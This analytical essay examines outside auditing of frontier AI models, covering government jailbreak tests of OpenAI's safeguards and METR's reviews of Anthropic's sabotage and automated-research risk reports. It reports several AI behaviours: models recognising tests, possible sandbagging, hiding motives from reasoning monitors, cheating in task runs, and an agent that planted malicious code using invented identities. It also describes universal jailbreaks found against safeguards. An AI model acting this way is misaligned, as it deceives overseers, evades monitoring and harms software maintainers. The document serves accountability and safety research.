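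A model's reasoning can give testers grounds to doubt a reassuring score, which they would miss if they saw only the score. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it had a reason to score below 50%. The model scored 99.6%, which looks honest. But in 52% of the samples it expressed at least moderate suspicion that it was in a test of this kind, and sometimes named the type of test.

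Fine-tuning can show that a model still has an ability it no longer displays. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This matters most if someone could steal the model or the developer lets customers fine-tune it.

With access to the internals, testers can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, which is usually much more efficient than guessing. Internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor can find examples of pandering by comparing answers. But if a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering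 than a failure to find examples. It isn't proof, because the methods for reading internals are still imperfect.

Auditors with full access to a model still can't see how the company uses it. Casper and colleagues therefore also want them to see code, training data, internal test results and deployment details, which they call outside-the-box access. For example, a complete copy of Claude wouldn't have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months.

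When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the publicly known voluntary audits of leading private models had relied mainly on black-box access. Developers have since given considerably more access, at least to testers they choose. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each listed what they had given government testers, including models without safeguards and private details of how the safeguards worked. Neither list included the models' weights or internal activity.

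### How access limits an auditor's conclusions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how far to trust an audit. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, plus some private information | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
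| 2, moderate | Months with partial access to internals, unredacted safety documents and staff | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

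In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described Level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended Level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible.

A Level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would take most of what the company said on trust. At Level 2, the auditor could rerun some of the company's tests and check whether it had followed its release rules. This could expose a company that had published only its best results.

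These limits weaken reassuring results much more than refutations, because a working jailbreak is just as good a counterexample when the tester had only one week and no access to the model's internals.

Even a careful audit can describe a different system from the one people use. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the developer changes a filter, connects a new tool or changes which requests go to which model. Under their proposal, auditors at Level 2 would verify that the system they tested is the one the company has deployed.

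### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's work with outside assessors into three tracks:

- **Independent evaluations.** Outside laboratories apply their own methods to early versions of a model. For GPT-5 they covered subjects such as hacking, deception and laboratory planning.
- **Methodology reviews.** Outsiders criticise OpenAI's tests instead of repeating them, as METR did for the open-weight gpt-oss models.
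- **Expert probing.** Specialists try out tasks from their own field and answer surveys. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a panel devised biological scenarios, ran them on a model without refusals, and scored how much it would help an expert or a novice.

Independent evaluations are the most likely to refute a claim, because outsiders choose the method. OpenAI uses the surveys from expert probing in its own assessment, so the company decides how to interpret them.

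Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking both confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is more worrying, because a company and a tester are most likely to disagree about the facts when the tester has found that the company is wrong.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing excerpts from its contracts, which few readers would otherwise see. In one, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any findings testers made by using them. The definition of an unreleased model covers individual snapshots, so a tester who found a flaw in an early snapshot might still need permission to publish it after OpenAI had released a slightly different one. A less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version without approval and ends most confidentiality duties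 after two years.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and payment never depends on the result. Several assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, have published their own reports after OpenAI reviewed them. OpenAI wrote that outside assessments had shaped its deployment decisions. But its examples are of improved tests and additional evidence. It gives no example of a release that it delayed or cancelled.

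### What the government institutes found

The two main government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both formerly called AI Safety Institutes. They tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Their agreements with AI companies are voluntary.

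OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the best account of what such testing can achieve. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

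The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. It could use prototypes of the safeguards, as well as models that did not refuse requests, and could read OpenAI's internal policies and the reasoning of the AI models that monitored conversations. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts and turned off individual protections so that the testers could attack the rest separately.

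The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some of them by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. Some of the flaws had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI didn't say how long these fixes took, but the two teams met roughly once a week, and the institute retested the safeguards after OpenAI strengthened them.

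By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

Anthropic gave the two institutes similar access, including live scores from its classifiers. It reported that one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so general that the company redesigned the safeguards instead of patching them. Most bounties lead to smaller corrections, but this was still only a correction to a safeguard. Neither company's account mentions a delayed release or a withdrawn safety claim.

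Most of the public detail also comes from the companies whose products had the flaws. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to private tools and safeguard details, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did much the same. Both governments endorsed the work, but readers can't compare the companies' versions with a full account from the testers.

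### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. The British institute judged the model the strongest it had tested on narrow hacking tasks, although the lead was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from accessing the most dangerous of these abilities.

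The institute attacked those safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, which isn't much of an obstacle for a skilled attacker. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. The successful participants in Anthropic's public challenge each took an estimated five times as long or more, but the systems, subjects and testers were all different, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards were better.

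OpenAI then made "several updates" to the safeguards. The version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked, but OpenAI still released the model.

The system card doesn't say that OpenAI had shown the jailbreak no longer worked. It says the final configuration blocked all verified, high-severity hacking jailbreaks from "these campaigns", but that phrase refers to separate testing by other outsiders. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim wrote that OpenAI claimed to have addressed the issue, and complained that the public had only the company's word for it. He accepted that the updates might have worked and that OpenAI could still catch attackers by monitoring their accounts, but he objected that the company alone decided whether that was good enough.

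OpenAI disclosed the failed check, which a less open company might have left out. But its internal safety group had concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", while the outsiders who had just defeated those safeguards couldn't say whether they could still do so. OpenAI had changed the safeguard because of the institute's finding, but nobody outside the company had confirmed that the change fixed the problem.

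Any agreement to test safeguards should include a retest. The developer would give the testers the exact configuration it planned to release and a way to confirm that the tested and released configurations matched. The testers would first repeat their original attack, then spend at least as long looking for variations, since a patch may block one wording and miss another. The developer would publish the result with the model, even if the retest had failed for technical reasons.

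A rule that testers must find no jailbreak at all could delay a release forever. The parties could avoid this by setting a threshold based on effort. For example, they could agree that the safeguards pass if experts need more than 40 hours to defeat them. The first jailbreak took six hours, so repeating the work needn't have taken weeks.

OpenAI also had an alternative to delaying the whole model. It already ran a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that gives vetted users hacking abilities it withholds from everyone else. If OpenAI had the technical means to restrict more of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities to those users until the institute finished, most customers would have lost very little.

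### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, and they published their results at the same time. The testers had plenty of expertise and no obvious reason to judge the other company's models favorably.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they generally resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. On tests of whether models invent facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, and its accuracy was still low when it did answer. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made things up more often.

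Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the OpenAI models. The o3 model behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

It is hard to identify any correction that resulted from these tests. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, flattered users less, invented fewer facts and resisted misuse better. But it also said that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its existing research priorities, so it might well have made the same improvements without Anthropic's tests. OpenAI recommended paying particular attention in future to how Claude handles factual questions, but its summary doesn't mention any changes Anthropic made in response.

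The tests were also less thorough than the participants' expertise might suggest. In one, OpenAI replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but it might have had other weaknesses that those conversations didn't test. Both companies also tested models that were already on sale, so a bad result couldn't have stopped a release.

### Who doesn't get access

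By default, OpenAI gives its assessors models that are public or nearly ready for release, and it provides deeper access when it agrees that a test needs it. An academic without an agreement can use only the ordinary product, often under terms that restrict attempts to jailbreak it. Most university research groups could not afford even the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

Invited testers may have very little time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and the versions it received differed slightly from the one OpenAI released two weeks later. It planned to repeat its tests on the released model. SecureBio didn't systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, so it couldn't say whether a determined user would get past the safeguards. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities if they limit how much text it can process. The British institute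 found that GPT-5.5's hacking results on simulated networks kept improving as the model processed more text, up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt.

Developers limit access partly because testers who can examine a model's internals might leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model. OpenAI says that sensitive access requires strict security, and that few outsiders have the equipment and expertise for its largest fine-tuning experiments. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a risk but think developers can manage it by having auditors run their analyses on company servers or visit company offices, as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

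The tests can be dangerous. In 2026 the British institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests of AI agents, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and hacking safeguards off. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside hacking tests.

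Weeks later, Anthropic declined to let the institute test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the institute might not get any more new models from either company.

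The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its findings, though it looks bad. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because of the model's abilities in hacking and biology. But Ticong noted that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. The British government said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic, and neither side said the relationship was over.

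Anthropic had meanwhile reported that in its simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute was well placed to check this claim, but without access before release, it couldn't do so while Anthropic could still easily change the model or delay the launch.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the US government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI. More staff and money would help CAISI, but a company could still withhold its next model. To prevent this, the government would need a legal right to test models before release and to retest them after the developer says it has fixed a problem.

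## Reviewers who read the unredacted risk report

Testing a model is of little use for challenging a claim that the risk of sabotage is "very low", because the claim rests on a long argument and on facts about training that only the company knows. Some developers therefore let an external reviewer read the private evidence and publish a judgement of the argument. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to narrow the gap between its own understanding of its systems and its evaluators' understanding.

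METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of one model in 2025 and has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It usually publishes what it asked for, where it disagreed and what the company changed, so its reviews are good evidence of whether this kind of access leads to corrections.

### From private draft to public verdict

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in the most detail. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. On August 20, 2025, it gave a small team at METR a draft of its report showing the planned redactions and their replacement text. METR also received a critique by an internal Anthropic team and unredacted samples from earlier tests. It could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel, and Anthropic let it talk to Apollo Research about tests of an early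 version of Opus 4.

METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of facts that had to be true for METR's analysis to hold. The company had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had first used such a checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The version for Anthropic had ten main items, including these:

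- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to its thresholds.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests at any stage of training, and monitoring should have caught it if it had.
- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

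An outsider could hardly verify any of these assumptions by testing the model, and a false one could invalidate much of the analysis. For example, if a model had learned to underperform, low scores on tests of dangerous abilities would be very weak evidence that it lacked them. The checklist requires the company to state such assumptions in writing. Anthropic's answers remain private, but METR asked the company to let its own employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

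METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers about model training, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could approach other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies, so this was a very limited check on the answers.

METR acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith. For instance, it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Such a developer could say that it knew of no problem without having looked for one, or leave an awkward result out of both the report and the correspondence. A favourable verdict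 therefore means that the argument holds up if the company has been honest.

Anthropic checked METR's pilot review before publication, under their non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR said both sides had informally understood that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions about risk. But the terms for the next sabotage review, in March 2026, gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication. METR said it wanted to limit future checks to redactions. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. Without that permission, a company could veto a critical review without anyone outside knowing it existed.

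### Whether the redactions matter

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions as well as the argument. METR used four criteria in both of its sabotage reviews:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave publicly
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency
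- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report

Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted text from the pilot report that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR agreed that the redacted text fell into these categories. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one another. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked the place of every redaction, which readers couldn't have checked themselves.

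METR asked for one improvement. Anthropic had redacted the information it used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and METR considered this information important to the argument. Anthropic kept the figures private but added a description of what it had shown METR, so readers now knew that this part of the case depended on figures they couldn't check.

METR checked the label on each of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 risk report. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR thought that label should also have mentioned Anthropic's operational security. METR accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information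 in one of them with little downside.

Materiality is the most useful of the four criteria for a reader. If the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, as METR said of Opus 4.6, a critic with only the public version isn't missing much of the argument. If it had a large influence, the critic has to rely on METR. METR's statements about this can be very short. One sentence in its *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies, saying that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

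The criteria don't apply to evidence that was never in the report. METR did not assess whether the report should have included what Anthropic told METR privately about Opus 4.6.

### gpt-oss and OpenAI's unpublished thresholds

METR's review for OpenAI concerned gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. OpenAI can't recall such a model or add a filter later. Before release, OpenAI therefore tried to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it on biology and hacking, to see whether it would reach "High", a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

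OpenAI asked METR and other reviewers to criticise this method. It gave them a draft paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier experiment on another model, o4-mini. The reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth only partly addressed, which may explain the difference.

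Some of these improved the evidence. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions, so this test might decide whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on laboratory instructions containing deliberate errors, to give it a better chance of doing well. The correction made models look less dangerous and the training could make gpt-oss look more dangerous, which suggests that METR was trying to get an accurate result rather than an alarming one.

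OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, to publish clear criteria for High. It replied that it decided through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

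Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to these thresholds unless somebody else holds a dated copy. METR accepted that new tests can force a developer to change its thresholds. It suggested that OpenAI could update them regularly, as long as it showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. Showing them to reviewers in confidence would have been very little trouble for OpenAI, since METR was already reading its unpublished drafts under a non-disclosure agreement.

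OpenAI also asked METR to remove part of its review. In the passage about criteria for High, METR had discussed differences between the draft paper and the published one, and OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential. METR complied, disclosed the removal in a footnote and said its conclusions hadn't changed. Keeping drafts confidential is normal in business, but here it prevented readers from learning what had changed on the point in dispute.

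### The pilot sabotage report

METR's questions about the pilot report exposed a wrong answer. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the reasoning Opus 4 writes down before it acts. If the model can't plan anything complicated without writing it down, staff or automated monitors have a good chance of catching a harmful plan. This is less reassuring if training penalised the model for what it wrote, because the model may have learned to leave out incriminating thoughts.

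In its checklist answers, Anthropic said the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic found the evidence itself and told METR, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. Whoever first answered probably hadn't looked closely enough. Honest mistakes like this are probably common in large companies, and a reviewer can catch them by asking a specific question twice. An outsider with only the public report would have had no reason to ask.

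METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical one would probably change the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of its review contained 17 minor and six significant objections. The published version had nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. The number fell mostly because Anthropic had changed the report or answered the objections.

The correction about training pressure strengthened METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. METR thought Opus 4 might conceal bad motives by habit, without needing to work out how in writing. The model might also recognise a test without writing that down, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR became slightly less confident in Anthropic's conclusion but still agreed with it, mainly because the model's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

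Anthropic's internal team reached a similar conclusion. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said that both groups of reviewers disagreed on some points but agreed that the risk was very low. He added that METR had no financial relationship with the company, which makes its agreement more credible than agreement from Anthropic's own staff. But both groups worked from much the same evidence, most of it supplied by Anthropic.

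### Two reviews of Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which made its influence on the report easier to trace. The first covered the report as METR received it on February 11, and the second covered a version that Anthropic had revised after reading METR's comments. METR recommended reading the first review, which shows what Anthropic had been prepared to argue before anyone outside the company objected.

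METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after the revision. It had objected that Anthropic looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, when earlier stages might also produce them. It had also asked Anthropic to state more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as claims that someone could test and refute. In its second review, METR still complained that Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

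METR's main remaining doubt was about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from these tests. METR recorded its own view as "uncertain", because the model could probably recognise many of the scenarios as artificial. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it hadn't used identical checks for the two models. Anthropic's tests had missed some mild misbehaviour of this kind, so METR suspected that they might have missed other things.

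Anthropic's private answers sometimes helped its case and sometimes hurt it. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

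One of METR's better catches didn't need private evidence. To show that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But according to the public system card, three of them had first said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that being singled out could also have put pressure on them. METR considered this a minor issue, but the difference between none and five out of 16 seems rather important when deciding how much weight to give the survey.

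METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence yet when it decided to release the model.

When Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

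### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the evidence

METR was harsher about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR judged the evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only what Anthropic presented.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR notes that Anthropic again relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Its own research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic's summary of the results also counted one missing answer as a "no".

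The miscount was careless, but correcting it barely changes the statistics. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer "no", up to about 17% of all staff might still answer "yes", using the same 95% standard as the rule of three. With 15 answers, the limit is about 18%. The bigger problem is that even a perfect survey would only measure what employees believe about a model, while Anthropic's claim was about what the model can do.

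METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which had focused on models that could fully automate research and overlooked the possibility that models could greatly speed up research before they could automate it. Within six months, this had become the main disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. This agreement is compatible with METR's criticism, because a conclusion can be right even when the argument offered for it is flawed. A reviewer who has other evidence for the conclusion should report both judgements. People may still quote only the agreement. Anthropic could truthfully say that METR shared its conclusion without mentioning that METR had found Anthropic's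 own evidence insufficient to establish it.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text and published an updated review to cover the changes. According to METR's *Updates* page, the reviews came out on May 8, about three months after the period the report covered. That was too late to help anyone deciding in February whether to rely on Opus 4.6.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, could request an outside review but hadn't, as thezvi pointed out at the time. METR later reviewed two sections of the report.

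*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the danger that a model might act against its users or developer. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, since they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

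METR had far more evidence on research speed-up, because Anthropic also gave it extensive internal data. The public and private versions of the report gave quite different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

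The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. If the central estimate is just below two and is more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is less than half but could still be substantial. A reader of the public version might well have thought the figure was 1.3. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

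The number matters because Anthropic had built a capability threshold around it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in Anthropic's policy from July 2026, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
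- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computing power or other resources.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which they called an early warning. This is easy to understand because the threshold requires only that the speed-up be *plausibly* due to AI, and Anthropic can meet it by *expecting* a doubling before it observes one. A company that privately thought its speed-up had plausibly passed a factor of two was at least very close to meeting these conditions.

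Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public statement compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. The threshold compares the pace of improvement in models with an earlier pace. Researchers could work twice as fast without models improving twice as fast, for instance if they had to wait for computing power. Anthropic's statement could therefore have been true whether or not its models had crossed the threshold. But a reader who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" in a report on a threshold of two would naturally take it to mean that they hadn't.

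METR published the review together with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted material, concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She could compare METR's findings with the threshold because Anthropic had published it. Nobody could make the same comparison for OpenAI's biological risk thresholds, because they were private.

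### What changed on November 10

On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. This concession is a change at the level of decisions, but it counts as a correction only if METR's finding caused it.

The timing suggests that METR may have had some influence. Anthropic knew METR's conclusions before the public did, because it had the right to redact the review. METR had also been examining Anthropic's data and questioning its researchers since August, so the company had months to consider METR's doubts.

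However, Anthropic was already moving in this direction. Cotra noted on November 6 that, in a filing earlier that week, the company had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. Anthropic had all the data METR used and could have reached the same conclusion itself. A company about to sell shares also has a strong legal reason not to understate something investors might consider important.

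Anthropic said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones, whereas METR argued that the models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reasoning allowed it to accept the threshold in November without conceding that it had been wrong in August, and its statement reads as if Anthropic intended this.

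So the public record shows only that Anthropic moved in about three months from "not yet by a factor of 2" to saying that it had met a threshold defined by a factor of two, and that METR publicly argued for something close to that position before Anthropic adopted it. METR's role could have been anything from decisive to irrelevant. Dated drafts of the filing, or an explanation from Anthropic of what had changed since the week before, would help establish how much METR influenced the decision. The correction about training pressure in the pilot report was a smaller change, but it is much better evidence of METR's influence because METR recorded Anthropic's first answer, its own question and the revised answer.

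The timing of the reviews also limited what they could change. Only the gpt-oss review took place before a release, and OpenAI had excluded the question of whether to release the model. The others covered models that were already in use, at least inside Anthropic.

| Review | METR's access | Main disagreement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Draft paper, description of training data, transcripts, a meeting with researchers | OpenAI had no clear public criteria for "High" | OpenAI improved its tests and adopted nine of 17 recommendations by its own count, but kept its thresholds private |
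| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, checklist answers, one interview | Opus 4 might conceal bad motives without writing them down | Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure and revised the report |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | The model might recognise tests and behave differently in them | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues |
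| Automated research, February 2026 report | Additional private materials, including some from the previous review | The evidence didn't support the conclusion | METR expected changes to the text, and both sides kept the conclusion that risk was very low |
| August 2026 report, reviewed in October and November | Internal report for both sections, plus extensive data on research speed-up | The July models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but METR's influence is unproven |

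## Evaluators who work inside the company

A reviewer starts from a document that the company wrote, which may omit problems the company didn't know about. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and can choose what to look at. METR had to ask twice about training pressure before Anthropic corrected its answer for the pilot sabotage report. Someone who could open the training records might have found the mistake without asking. An embedded evaluator could also have discovered the missing classifiers on the contractors' platforms, which Anthropic hadn't noticed, but only if they had thought to check there.

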